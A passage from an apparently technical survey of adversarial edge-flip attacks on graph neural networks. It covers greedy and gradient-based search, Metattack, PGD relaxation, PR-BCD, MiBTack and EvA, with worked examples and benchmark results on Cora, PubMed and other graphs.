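| insert $v$–$w$, then insert $v$–$w'$ | −0.36 |
| insert $v$–$w$, then delete $v$–$u$ | −0.50 |

No single flip changes the prediction, but two can. Greedy search inserts $v$–$w$ and then deletes $v$–$u$. These two flips are the best of the 15 possible pairs on these four nodes.

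Deleting $v$–$u$ has no effect at the start because $v$ and $u$ have the same score, so averaging them changes nothing. Once $w$ is attached, $u$ provides half of the positive contribution to the margin, and the same deletion lowers the margin by 0.60. An attacker who scored every flip once and took the top two would miss this deletion and instead insert $v$–$w$ and $v$–$w'$, which tie at 0.10, finishing at −0.36. The greedy attack does better here because it scores the flips again after each one.

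Greedy search can miss a pair of flips that changes the prediction. Suppose the attacker controls only one account, a new isolated node $b$ with the score $+1$, so that every flip must touch $b$, and suppose $w$ has the score $-8$ instead of $-2$. Linking $b$ to $v$ raises the margin to 1.12, since $b$ supports the correct class. Linking $b$ to $w$ leaves it at 1, because $w$ is still too far from the target to affect it. Making both links lowers the margin to −0.14 and changes the prediction. Greedy search instead links $b$ to $u$ first, which lowers the margin to 0.92, and the best second flip then lowers it only to 0.89.

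Choosing edges one at a time can miss a good combination of flips when none of them improves the attack by itself. An attacker with a budget of two can avoid this by testing pairs of flips, of which there are only 3.7 million for a direct attack on Cora. With a budget of five, there are too many sets to test.

### Gradients on edges that are 0 or 1

Nettack's quick update depends on the linear model. For other models an attacker would have to run the network once per candidate flip, which is slow when the whole graph is open to attack. Gradients offer a shortcut. If the entries of $A$ could take any value, the derivative $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial A_{uv}$ would give the rate at which the loss rises as the edge grows stronger, and one backward pass through the network computes this rate for every pair of nodes. The attacker then scores each pair by

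$$S_{uv} = (1-2A_{uv})\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{uv}},$$

where the factor in front reverses the sign for existing edges, since the only possible change to them is removal. The attacker flips the pair with the highest score and computes new gradients. *Surrogate Representation Learning with Isometric Mapping for Gray-box Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2021) compares the gradient in this role to a "reference book" for finding promising flips.

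A derivative describes a very small change, but a flip goes all the way from 0 to 1 or back. In the small graph above, the slope of the margin as $v$–$w$ begins to grow from zero is −2.75, while inserting the whole edge lowers the margin by only 0.90. The slope overstates the effect because the growing edge also raises the degrees of $v$ and $w$, which shrinks its own weight. At the next step, the slopes predict that inserting $v$–$w'$ will lower the margin by 1.62 and deleting $v$–$u$ will lower it by 0.32, but the true reductions are 0.46 and 0.60. A gradient-based attacker would therefore choose the insertion and finish at −0.36 instead of −0.50.

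The gradient can even have the wrong sign. For a spare node with the score $0.6$, the slope of the margin at zero is $+0.011$, so the edge appears to help the target, but inserting it fully changes the margin by $-0.011$. Zügner and colleagues plotted gradients against the actual change in loss in a real network and found that the two often differed considerably, sometimes in sign. They also compared Nettack with the fast gradient sign method, an attack designed for images, which they adapted to make whole flips. On PolBlogs the gradient attack left 41% of targets correctly classified, compared with 6% for Nettack. Linking the target to random nodes of other classes left 36%, so the gradient attack did slightly worse than random choices that used the labels. On Cora-ML the gradient attack did nearly as well as Nettack, leaving 3% compared with 1%.

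Gradient attacks work well when the attacker deletes only one edge. Dai and colleagues let their gradient attack, GradArgmax, delete one edge within two steps of each target, and accuracy on Cora fell from 81.0% to 71.3%. Trying every permitted deletion, the best any method can do, lowered it to 70.7%. The results on Citeseer and PubMed were equally close to the optimum. A single deletion has no interactions with other deletions for the attack to miss, and a typical target has few edges within two steps, so the attack has few candidates to misrank.

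Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, tried to correct the error by averaging the gradient over the whole flip. Their attack, AtkSE, uses the ordinary gradient to pick 64 candidates, sets each candidate edge to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and averages the gradients at those values. With the weights held fixed, the exact average from 0 to 1 equals the change in loss from making the flip, so AtkSE approximates what Nettack computes exactly. It saves time because one backward pass can handle 16 candidates together if few of them share a node.

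The surrogate model is another source of error. Retraining it 500 times on the same graph from different random starting weights gave average gradients of about 0.004 and 0.007 on two edges, and attacking the edge with the higher average did more damage. But the two distributions overlapped, so an attacker who trained only one surrogate could easily rank the edges in the wrong order. AtkSE reduces this noise by carrying over part of the gradient from earlier flips. On Cora, with 5% of edges changed, removing the averaging step raised the victim's accuracy from 73.7% to 74.6%, while removing the carry-over raised it to 75.2%, so in that test the surrogate's instability weakened the attack more than the jump from 0 to 1 did.

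Neither correction deals with flips that interact. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) reports many pairs of edges where each flip alone lowers the loss but both together raise it. On individual targets, PR-BCD, the gradient attack of Geisler and colleagues, did better than *EvA*'s search method with a budget of one flip and worse with two or more. On Cora-ML, with up to ten flips per target, PR-BCD failed on 16 nodes and *EvA*'s search failed on 2. The paper suggests that greedy choice can find the best attack for budgets of up to two and that the problem becomes much harder beyond three. The account $b$ above is an exception at two, but only when the attacker can touch just one node.

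### Metattack: poisoning a whole graph

Nettack is designed to attack one target node. Zügner and Günnemann wanted to lower a model's overall accuracy by changing the graph before training. They tried running Nettack repeatedly on random targets with every node as a possible attacker, but its time and memory then grow with the cube of the number of nodes. With a budget of 5% of the edges, it did not finish within three days on Cora-ML or PolBlogs.

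Their alternative, Metattack, treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter, a setting that someone fixes before training begins. Researchers had already tuned hyperparameters by differentiating through the training process, and Metattack does the same in order to make the trained model worse. Suppose training takes $T$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$, starting from weights $\theta_0$. The gradient of the attacker's loss after training, called the *meta-gradient*, is

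$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{dA} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial \theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}, \qquad \frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dA} = \frac{d\theta_t}{dA} - \alpha\,\frac{d}{dA}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_t, A).$$

The first term is the gradient an evasion attacker would use, with the weights held fixed. The second accounts for the edge's effect on the weights, which the attacker computes by backpropagating through every training step to $\theta_0$.

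Each round of the attack starts with new random weights and trains the same kind of linear surrogate as Nettack for 100 steps. The attacker then computes the meta-gradient for all pairs of nodes, multiplies it by the sign factor $(1-2A_{uv})$, and makes the allowed flip with the highest score. A budget of 5% of Cora-ML's edges is 399 flips, so the attack trains 399 surrogates.

The table shows the percentage of unlabelled nodes that a GCN misclassified after training on the changed graph. The Metattack figures are for the self-training version. The last column shows a random baseline that uses the true labels of all nodes to delete edges within classes and insert edges between them.

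| Graph | No attack | Metattack, 1% of edges | Metattack, 5% | Metattack, 10% | Random baseline, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 16.6 | 17.0 | 24.5 | 34.5 | 19.5 |
| Citeseer | 28.5 | 29.2 | 34.6 | 38.6 | 29.7 |
| PolBlogs | 6.4 | 11.4 | 22.5 | 26.1 | 14.4 |

With a 5% budget on Cora-ML, the attack caused about 200 extra errors among some 2,500 unlabelled nodes, or one for every two flips. On Citeseer, changing 5% of the edges made the GCN less accurate than a classifier that ignored the graph and used only the words. A 1% budget had almost no effect on either citation graph.

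Most of the attack's effect depends on the second term of the meta-gradient. When Zügner and Günnemann dropped it, the misclassification rate on Cora-ML with a 5% budget was 17.2%, barely above the 16.6% without an attack. Knowing the correct labels mattered less. An attacker with every node's true label did better than self-training on PolBlogs (25.6% against 22.5%) but worse on Cora-ML (21.0% against 24.5%), which suggests that errors in the search are large compared with errors in the guessed labels.

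The method needs a lot of memory, because the meta-gradient has an entry for every pair of nodes and the attacker must also keep the weights from all 100 training steps. Zügner and Günnemann also proposed a version that adds up ordinary gradients during training, so it doesn't need to store earlier weights. It usually did less damage (20.7% on Cora-ML with a 5% budget, in the form that uses both kinds of labels). They estimated that an ordinary graphics card could handle graphs of up to about 20,000 nodes, roughly the size of PubMed.

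Later attacks did better than these 2019 figures. AtkSE, which, like Metattack, flips one edge at a time, lowered a GCN's accuracy on PolBlogs to 71.5%, compared with 75.8% for Metattack in the same test. Its average advantage over eight combinations of graph and model was 1.3 percentage points. In *Poisoning × Evasion*, Erdogan, Geisler and Günnemann (2023) dropped the greedy scheme and adjusted many edges at once. With 5% of edges changed, their poisoning attack lowered a GCN's accuracy from 78% to 46% on Cora and from 78% to 12% on PubMed. However, their models had only 20 labelled nodes per class, whereas Zügner and Günnemann labelled 10% of all nodes. Erdogan and colleagues link the large drop on PubMed to its small share of labels. Comparing their results with the 2019 figures therefore overstates the gain from the better search.

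The same experiments show how much poisoning depends on the transductive setting. When Erdogan and colleagues added the test nodes to Cora only after training, their poisoning attack lowered accuracy from 75% to 68%, while an evasion attack of the same size still lowered it to 42%. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) uses meta-gradients outside node classification, to attack models that predict missing edges.

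### Attackers who can only query the model

A black-box attacker, who can only submit graphs and read the model's output, could still run a greedy search, because scoring a flip requires only that output. But a direct attack on Cora would take 2,707 queries per flip, and the service's operator would probably notice. Research on query-only attacks therefore focuses on getting more information from each query.

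Dai and colleagues trained an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The agent observes the target and the current graph and flips one edge at a time. After the last flip it receives a reward of $+1$ if the model misclassifies the target and $-1$ if not, so the attack needs only the model's predicted label. Choosing among all pairs of nodes would be slow, so the agent picks one end of the edge and then the other. On Cora this replaces a choice among 3.7 million pairs with two choices among 2,708 nodes. Because the reward comes at the end, the agent can in principle learn to make a first flip that helps only when combined with the second, which greedy search cannot do.

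Their tests on node classification did not use that ability, since they allowed only one deletion per target. The agent lowered accuracy on Cora from 81.0% to 71.2%, close to the 70.7% reached by exhaustive search. They then applied the trained agent to 500 new targets without further queries. Accuracy fell from 80.2% to 75.0%, compared with 78.4% for random deletions and 70.8% for exhaustive search, so some of what the agent had learned carried over.

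*Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2022) considers an attacker who also sees the model's confidence scores and flips only the target's own edges. It treats the attack as a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses an option and learns only that option's result. The attacker keeps a vector with a value between 0 and 1 for each possible edge of the target. In each round, the attacker adds a tiny random change to the vector, flips the edges with the largest values, queries the model once, and uses the resulting margin to estimate which way to move the vector. Estimating each entry of the gradient separately would take two queries per node in the graph.

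Wang and colleagues prove that the attack's *regret*, its total shortfall over $T$ queries compared with the best fixed set of flips, is at most of order $\sqrt{N}\,T^{3/4}$, so the average shortfall per query shrinks as $T$ grows. The proof assumes a convex loss, and they acknowledge that the loss is often not convex. For Cora's 2,708 nodes and their 50 queries, the bound allows an average shortfall of about 20 before any constant factor, whereas a margin between two probabilities can vary only between $-1$ and $1$. Unless the constant is very small, the bound is too loose to be informative there, and the evidence for the method is experimental. With 50 queries and five flips, their attack changed the predictions of more than 80% of targets on three citation graphs, while the reinforcement-learning attack managed at most 80%. Reinforcement learning needed 1.5 to 3 times as many queries to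 reach the same success rate.

EvA (Akhondzadeh and colleagues) uses a genetic algorithm and also needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients. It starts with random sets of flips, each within the budget, and scores every set by running the model on the changed graph. It then keeps the best sets, combines pairs of them into new sets, and makes random replacements to maintain variety. Because it scores whole sets, it can keep two flips that work only together. On average it lowered accuracy about 11% further than the best earlier attack.

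Dai and colleagues had tried a genetic algorithm in 2018, but other researchers largely dropped the idea because gradient attacks did better. EvA differs mainly in how it scores candidate sets of edges. On Cora-ML, with a budget of 5% of the edges attached to the attacked nodes, a version close to the 2018 attack scored sets by cross-entropy and left the model with 79% accuracy. Scoring sets by the model's accuracy instead lowered that to 54%. When the target is a single node, accuracy can only be 0 or 1, so the search can't detect partial progress, and EvA uses a smooth function of the margin instead. EvA needs many queries, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues concede that the number can be unrealistic in some settings. It suits a researcher measuring how fragile a model is better than an outsider probing someone else's service.

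## Relaxing edges to continuous values

Greedy search chooses edge flips one at a time, whereas Xu and colleagues optimize all the flips together. They let each flip take any value between 0 and 1, instead of only 0 or 1. This *relaxation* turns the attack into a smooth problem that gradient methods can handle, and the values are converted back to 0 or 1 only at the end.

For each pair of nodes, a number $p_{uv}$ between 0 and 1 replaces $P_{uv}$ in the formula for the changed graph. If $p_{uv}=0.3$, an absent edge gets weight 0.3 and an existing edge drops to 0.7. A GCN can process such a graph without modification, since a node's degree is the sum of its edge weights. The budget becomes $\sum_{u<v} p_{uv} \le \Delta$.

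The method is called projected gradient descent (PGD). In each iteration the attacker takes a step of size $\eta$ along the gradient of the loss,

$$a = p + \eta\,\nabla_p \mathcal{L},$$

which usually breaks the budget and may push some values outside the interval from 0 to 1. The attacker then replaces $a$ with the nearest permitted vector, called its *projection*, and repeats. Xu and colleagues ran 200 iterations and shrank the step size as $200/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the iteration number. A flip that gains weight early can lose it again once other flips turn out to do more damage.

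### The projection as a shift and a clip

The nearest permitted vector minimises $\tfrac12\sum_i (p_i-a_i)^2$ subject to $0\le p_i\le 1$ and $\sum_i p_i\le\Delta$, where $i$ runs over the pairs of nodes. The budget is the only condition that links the pairs. Putting a price $\mu\ge 0$ on each unit of budget removes that link and gives the Lagrangian

$$\sum_i\Big(\tfrac12(p_i-a_i)^2+\mu p_i\Big)-\mu\Delta,$$

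which the attacker can minimise separately for each pair. The derivative is zero at $p_i=a_i-\mu$. Each term is a parabola, so if that point lies outside the interval, the nearer end of the interval is best. The projection is therefore

$$p_i=\min\big(1,\max(0,\;a_i-\mu)\big).$$

If clipping $a$ to the interval already satisfies the budget, then $\mu=0$. Otherwise $\mu$ must be positive, which means the whole budget is used, so $\mu$ is the number that makes the clipped values add up to exactly $\Delta$. This sum falls as $\mu$ rises, so the attacker can find $\mu$ by bisection.

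If three candidate flips have values 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 after the gradient step, their sum is 1.9, which exceeds a budget of 1. Subtracting $\mu=0.3$ from each gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0, which add up to 1. Dividing each value by 1.9 would also meet the budget, but the results, 0.47, 0.37 and 0.16, are farther from the original values. The subtraction also sets weak candidates to exactly zero, so most of the possible flips are eliminated.

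### From probabilities back to edges

Xu and colleagues treat each final value as the probability of making that flip. They sample each flip independently and run the model on the resulting graph. In the example, the attacker makes only the 0.6 flip with probability 36% and only the 0.4 flip with probability 16%. Neither flip happens 24% of the time, and both happen 24% of the time, which exceeds the budget of 1.

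The projection keeps only the expected number of flips within the budget, so some samples exceed it. Xu and colleagues draw 20 samples, discard those over the budget and keep the most damaging of the rest. When a budget of 271 flips is spread over many small probabilities, the number of flips in a sample has a mean of 271 and a standard deviation of about 16, so nearly half the samples exceed the budget. Geisler and colleagues replace one of the 20 samples with the $\Delta$ flips of highest probability, which guarantees at least one valid graph.

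With 5% of the edges changed, PGD did more damage than a greedy gradient attack on the same fixed GCN. On Cora, the model misclassified 18.2% of test nodes before the attack, 25.2% after the greedy attack and 28.0% after PGD. On Citeseer, it misclassified 28.9%, 34.6% and 36.0%. Xu and colleagues also solved their two-level problem, in which the model's weights are refitted during the attack, by alternating 20 steps on the weights with one PGD step on the edge flips. Against the refitted model, this attack and Metattack caused similar error rates. On Cora, the rates were 30.8% for this attack and 29.6% for Metattack. On Citeseer, they were 39.6% for the better version of this attack and 39.7% for Metattack. Xu and colleagues caution that the refitted weights may be poor, which would inflate all four figures.

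### The gap between the relaxed and the discrete solution

Every real graph, where each edge is either present or absent, is also allowed in the relaxed problem, so the best relaxed attack is at least as strong as the best real one. It can be much stronger, but sampling a real graph from it then loses the extra strength. For example, in the small graph used earlier to illustrate greedy search, the target $v$ and its neighbour $u$ each have value $+1$, the isolated nodes $w$ and $w'$ each have value $-2$, and the attacker wants to push the margin of $v$ below zero. With a budget of one, the best real flip lowers the margin from 1.00 to 0.10, so the attack fails.

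In the relaxed problem, the attacker can add half of edge $v$–$w$ and half of edge $v$–$w'$. The degree of $v$ becomes 3, and the degrees of $w$ and $w'$ become 1.5. The target's weights in $\hat A^2$ are 0.389 on itself, 0.340 on $u$ and 0.236 on each of the two new neighbours (0.471 in total). The margin is $0.389+0.340-2\times0.471=-0.21$, so the relaxed attack succeeds with the same budget.

None of the graphs that the attacker can sample from this solution is both valid and successful:

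| Sampled flips | Probability | Margin of $v$ | Within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither edge | 25% | 1.00 | yes |
| one of the two | 50% | 0.10 | yes |
| both | 25% | −0.36 | no |

Splitting the budget between edges helps the attacker because the effect of an edge grows more slowly as its weight increases. Half an edge therefore does more than half the damage of a whole one, and the gradient overstates the effect of a whole edge. Adding $v$–$w$ with weight 0.5 lowers the margin by 0.72, about four fifths of the effect of the whole edge. The gradients for $v$–$w$ and $v$–$w'$ are also equal, so gradient steps don't favor either edge.

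Gradient ascent may not find the best relaxed solution either, since the loss isn't concave. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same relaxation to find the edges whose change most disturbs a graph filter, the linear building block of these networks. It acknowledges that gradient methods suit convex problems better, but argues that a local optimum can still give a damaging set of edge changes when the set is small. Geisler and colleagues recommend checking the relaxation error, which an attacker can do by comparing the loss on the weighted graph with the loss on the sampled one.

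### Losses for a shared budget

An attack on the whole graph must divide one budget among many nodes, and in PGD the gradient of the loss determines the division. The cross-entropy loss wastes much of it on nodes that the model already misclassifies. Suppose there are two classes, and let $m$ be a node's margin in raw scores, before the softmax. Its cross-entropy is then $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, and the table shows how fast this and three other losses grow as $m$ falls:

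| Margin $m$ | Cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner | Masked cross-entropy | Tanh margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 (clearly misclassified) | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| −0.5 (just misclassified) | 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 (just correct) | 0.38 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| 4 (clearly correct) | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

Cross-entropy is steepest at nodes that are already badly misclassified, which explains the waste. The other three columns are for losses that Geisler and colleagues compared with it. The Carlini–Wagner loss, $\min(-m,0)$, comes from attacks on image classifiers and has zero slope once a node is misclassified. However, its slope is the same for confident and borderline nodes, so an attacker could use the whole budget on confident nodes without changing any prediction.

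Geisler and colleagues proposed the masked cross-entropy, which averages the cross-entropy over only the correctly classified nodes. Its slope is largest at nodes that are barely classified correctly. This loss works very well in a greedy attack but hardly improved PGD, which they attribute partly to the projection. Once a node is misclassified, the flips responsible stop receiving gradient, but the projection still subtracts $\mu$ from their values at every step. The values shrink until the node is classified correctly again and the gradient returns, so the node swings back and forth across the decision boundary.

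Their second loss, the tanh margin, avoids this. It is $\tanh(-m)$, where, with more than two classes, $m$ is the correct class's score minus the highest wrong one. The loss is steepest at the boundary and flattens far from it on both sides. A node that has just crossed the boundary still receives a gradient, so the attack keeps moving it until it is well past the boundary, then uses the remaining budget on other nodes.

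The next table gives the accuracy of a GCN on Cora-ML after an attack on 10% of the edges. The model's accuracy on the unchanged graph was 82.7%.

| Loss | Greedy gradient attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 73.6% | 72.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 70.9% | 75.1% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 64.1% | 73.6% |
| Tanh margin | 65.3% | 66.2% |

Changing the loss mattered far more here than changing the search method. With cross-entropy, PGD did slightly better than the greedy attack, consistent with earlier results from Xu and colleagues, but with a suitable loss for each method, the greedy attack did slightly better. For PGD, cross-entropy sometimes did more damage than the tanh margin when Geisler and colleagues chose flips on an ordinary GCN and tested them on a defended model, particularly with large budgets. With 25% of the edges changed, one defended model had 68.4% accuracy after the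 cross-entropy attack and 71.6% after the tanh-margin attack.

### PR-BCD: searching a random block of edges

Like Metattack, PGD needs a value and a gradient for every pair of nodes. Ordinary graph software stores only the edges that exist, so the attack uses far more memory than the model it attacks. Geisler and colleagues give the sizes of the adjacency matrix in the two forms, with four bytes per entry in the dense one:

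| Graph | Nodes | Every pair stored | Only the edges stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,800 | 36 MB | 0.17 MB |
| PubMed | 19,700 | 1.6 GB | 1.8 MB |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,300 | 115 GB | 23 MB |
| Products | 2.4 million | 24 TB | 2.5 GB |
| Papers100M | 111 million | 49 PB | 32 GB |

The projected gradient descent (PGD) attack needs several times the memory of the dense adjacency matrix, because it also stores gradients and intermediate results. On PubMed, which researchers had often treated as a large graph, PGD took about 20 GB, while the graphics card used for most of these experiments had 11 GB.

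The solution has few non-zero values, since the budget is small compared with the number of pairs. Geisler and colleagues therefore keep only a block of $b$ candidate pairs in memory at any time. Their attack, Projected Randomized Block Coordinate Descent (PR-BCD), runs as follows:

1. Draw $b$ pairs of nodes at random and give each a value close to zero.
2. Run the model on the weighted graph and compute gradients for the pairs in the block only.
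3. Take a gradient step and project the values onto the budget, as in PGD.
4. Remove the pairs whose values have fallen to zero and draw new random pairs in their place. If more than half of the values are still positive, remove the weakest half of the block.
5. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing pairs and fine-tune the values that remain, with a shrinking step size.
6. Sample a graph with whole edges from the best round, as in PGD.

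The attack needs memory proportional to the block size $b$ on top of what the model uses, regardless of the number of nodes. The block must be larger than the budget, which attackers usually set as a fraction of the edges, so in practice $b$ grows with the number of edges.

On a large graph, this search never examines most of the pairs. The 169,343 nodes of ogbn-arxiv form about 14.3 billion pairs, and a block of 10 million pairs, resampled 50 times, would cover at most 500 million of them, or 3.5%. The attack still works, presumably because many different edges do nearly the same damage and the search needs to find only some of them. Geisler and colleagues found that PR-BCD was about as strong as PGD on small graphs over a wide range of block sizes. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, though more rounds could partly make up for a small block. Erdogan and colleagues also found that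 very small blocks weakened the attack, and that it improved little further once the search covered a large part of the matrix.

PR-BCD's memory savings did not weaken the attack on Cora-ML. With 10% of the edges changed, a GCN kept 64.5% accuracy after PR-BCD and 66.2% after PGD. On ogbn-arxiv, training the model for 500 rounds and attacking it for 500 more took less than two minutes in total. Products was the largest graph on which Geisler and colleagues attacked all test nodes at once. Changing about 2% of its edges brought accuracy below 60%, the level of a model that ignores edges.

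Attacks on a single target can scale to larger graphs because the block then contains only possible edges of that target. On Papers100M, Geisler and colleagues attacked PPRGo, a model that replaces repeated message passing with a single average weighted by personalised PageRank. Changing the edges into one node alters only one row of the matrix used to compute those weights, so a known formula for updating a matrix inverse gives the new weights without recomputing the whole inverse. The attack and the model together used less than 11 GB of memory. They estimate that a conventional attack would need about an exabyte (a million terabytes).

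PR-BCD also computes its gradients on the model under attack instead of a linear surrogate. In tests on Cora-ML, it was slightly stronger than Nettack. On ogbn-arxiv, with a budget of a quarter of the target's degree, it succeeded on 92% of targets against a GCN, compared with 58% for SGA, an attack that uses a linear surrogate to choose flips from a small subgraph.

#### The greedy version

Greedy Randomized Block Coordinate Descent (GR-BCD) also uses a random block, but without fractional values. In each of $E$ rounds, the attacker computes gradients for the block, flips the $\Delta/E$ pairs with the highest scores, and draws a new block. GR-BCD has no learning rate or final sampling step, and its block does not need to exceed the budget, so it can handle slightly larger problems than PR-BCD. It was the strongest attack of the group on the GCN above, reducing accuracy to 62.2%.

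GR-BCD rarely reverses a flip, and Geisler and colleagues expect this weakness to matter most when the attacker targets a model other than a GCN or designs the attack around a defence. Their transfer tests fit this expectation. A model that first removes fine detail from the adjacency matrix had 75.5% accuracy after flips from GR-BCD and 72.4% after flips from PR-BCD.

#### Attacking before and after training

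Because PR-BCD takes little compute, Erdogan and colleagues could run it inside another attack. They consider an attacker who changes the graph before training and again before the model classifies its test nodes. In one version, the attacker poisons the graph with half the budget and runs an evasion attack with the other half. In the other, every poisoning iteration includes an evasion attack, so the attacker chooses the poisoned edges to account for the later changes.

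With a total budget of 5% of the edges, the better of the two versions reduced a GCN's accuracy to 35% on Cora and 3% on PubMed. Evasion alone reduced it to 41% on both graphs, and poisoning alone also did less damage than the combined attack. Against a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, evasion alone did more damage on Cora than the combined attack, reducing accuracy to 22% rather than 29%.

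### MiBTack: letting the budget move

PGD and PR-BCD need a budget before they start. MiBTack, the minimum-budget attack that Zhang and colleagues designed for single targets, does not.

The attacker starts with a budget of one and alternates between two updates. The first takes a gradient step and projects the result under the current budget $\Delta$. Unlike the projection of Xu and colleagues, this one subtracts the $(\Delta+1)$-th largest value from every entry and sets negative results to zero, so at most $\Delta$ entries stay positive. With a budget of 1, it subtracts 0.7 from the values 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, which leaves 0.2, 0 and 0. The attacker then turns every positive entry into a whole flip and runs the model on that graph. Because this evaluates a discrete graph in every iteration, the attack needs no sampling at the end.

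The second update changes the budget according to the result of that check:

$$\Delta \leftarrow \begin{cases}\min\big(\Delta-1,\;(1-\beta)\Delta\big) & \text{if the model misclassifies the target,}\\[2pt] \max\big(\Delta+1,\;(1+\beta)\Delta\big) & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

Zhang and colleagues set $\beta=0.1$, so the budget changes by one flip at a time up to ten flips and by 10% above that. The search moves back and forth across the decision boundary and records the smallest successful set of flips found so far. Once it reaches the boundary, it gradually shrinks both step sizes and stops after a fixed number of further iterations.

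The starting point also matters when there are many classes. For one paper in Cora, the model gave the correct topic a probability of 0.857 and the other six topics between 0.004 and 0.055. The most likely wrong topic leads the others by so little that it may not be the easiest to reach. MiBTack therefore tries a single flip towards each wrong class, picks the class where that flip lowers the margin most, and starts from there. Removing this step raised the total number of flips for 250 Cora targets from 330 to 364. Replacing the moving-budget search with a greedy one raised it to 385.

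Zhang and colleagues compared the attacks on 250 randomly chosen test nodes in each graph. The greedy attacks kept adding flips until the model misclassified the target. PGD used a budget equal to the target's degree. The totals for a GCN were:

| Graph | MiBTack | Nettack | Greedy gradient attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 330 | 357 | 384 | about 780 |
| Citeseer | 444 | 438 | 484 | about 690 |
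| PolBlogs | 1,961 | 2,011 | 2,038 | about 7,100 |
| PubMed | 348 | 354 | 357 | about 740 |

MiBTack and the two greedy attacks changed the prediction for every target, while PGD left some targets correctly classified despite using far more flips. PGD's high totals come from the budget that Zhang and colleagues gave it, so they are little evidence of how well it searches. The comparison with Nettack is more informative, and MiBTack's advantage there is small. On Cora, MiBTack needed 1.3 flips per target and Nettack needed 1.4, and on Citeseer Nettack did slightly better. When most targets need only one or two flips, a greedy search has few chances to go wrong. MiBTack saved the most flips on PolBlogs, where an average target needed about eight.

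A minimal attack leaves the target barely misclassified, so retraining the model on the changed graph can undo it. For poisoning, Zhang and colleagues require the margin to fall below $-\gamma$ instead of zero. Raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.2 brought accuracy on the targets close to zero after retraining, but required more edge flips.

### Other ways to handle the constraints

Researchers can change the projection to impose other limits on the attacker. LR-BCD, a version of PR-BCD for local budgets, takes edges in order of decreasing probability and skips any that would exceed a node's limit. *Blackknife* (2026) applies the relaxation to heterogeneous graphs, which have several types of nodes and edges. Its attacker uses a surrogate model and does not query the target model. Each candidate edge deletion or addition at the attacked node gets a value between 0 and 1. The projection enforces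 the budget and pairs deletions with additions of the same edge type, so that the attack rewires the node's connections instead of only adding to them.

*Attack by Unlearning* (2026) avoids projecting during the search by writing each edge weight as the sigmoid of an unrestricted number, so the weight always lies between 0 and 1. It enforces whole edges only at the end. The paper argues that rounding in every iteration erases progress, because if a gradient step raises an absent edge from 0 to 0.2, rounding returns it to 0 and small gains never add up. This objection applies to methods that round to whole edges during the search. The projection of Xu and colleagues keeps fractions, so a value of 0.2 stays above 0 as long as the shift $\mu$ is smaller than 0.2. A drawback of the sigmoid is that its slope is close to zero when a weight is near 0 or 1, so such weights change slowly.

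### How much the relaxed attacks miss

PR-BCD remains a standard test, and Ngo and colleagues include it in their 2026 benchmark, but its results can be far from the best possible attack. Akhondzadeh and colleagues compared it with EvA, their genetic search over whole sets of flips, on a GCN trained on part of Cora-ML. Each attack could change up to 10% of the edges attached to the test nodes. Accuracy fell to 58.5% under PR-BCD and 42.0% under EvA. On PubMed, it fell to 55.5% and 42.9%.

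Akhondzadeh and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the search, since both attacks had sensible objectives (PR-BCD used the tanh margin). They suggest that PR-BCD gets stuck in local optima while EvA's genetic search explores more widely. Their tests with more computing power support this explanation. PR-BCD barely improved when they raised its block size from 500 to 4 million pairs on PubMed or ran it for longer, whereas EvA kept improving with larger populations and more rounds.

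EvA's advantage over PR-BCD depends on the size of the graph. On ogbn-arxiv, with a 1% budget, accuracy was 66.9% under EvA and 66.3% under PR-BCD. EvA became the stronger attack only when Akhondzadeh and colleagues split the test nodes into groups and attacked one group after another, which lowered accuracy to 61.1%. Splitting the nodes also strengthened PR-BCD considerably, more than using the largest block that fitted on one graphics card, but PR-BCD still did less damage than EvA.

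## Changing edges compared with changing features

The attacks described so far flip edges. An attacker could instead change node features, for example by adding words to a paper. In a GCN, this alters the messages a node sends to its neighbours, whereas an edge flip alters which nodes exchange messages. An edge flip also changes the weights on the two nodes' other edges through the degree normalisation.

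### Feature changes add up, edge flips interact

Nettack's linear surrogate model makes the difference exact. For a target $t$ with correct class $y$ and a rival class $c$, the margin is

$$M_t=\sum_u [\hat A^2]_{tu}\sum_i X_{ui}\,(W_{iy}-W_{ic}),$$

where $u$ runs over nodes and $i$ over words. Adding word $i$ to node $u$ changes the margin by $[\hat A^2]_{tu}(W_{iy}-W_{ic})$. No other entry of $X$ appears in that expression, so the effect is the same whatever other words the attacker has already changed.

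In the small graph used earlier, the target $v$ and its neighbour $u$ each have weight 1/2 in the margin. If adding a certain word to a node lowers that node's value by 0.6, then adding it to either $v$ or $u$ lowers the margin by 0.3, and adding it to both lowers the margin by exactly 0.6. Edge flips on the same graph don't add up like this. Inserting either $v$–$w$ or $v$–$w'$ alone lowers the margin by 0.90, but inserting both lowers it by 1.36, not 1.80.

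An attacker who changes only features can therefore solve the linear problem exactly. For each wrong class, they sort the permitted changes by their effect on the margin and take the $\Delta$ best, then use the set that gives the lowest margin. On Cora this takes six sorts. Sorting doesn't solve the equivalent problem for edges, because the effect of each flip depends on the others.

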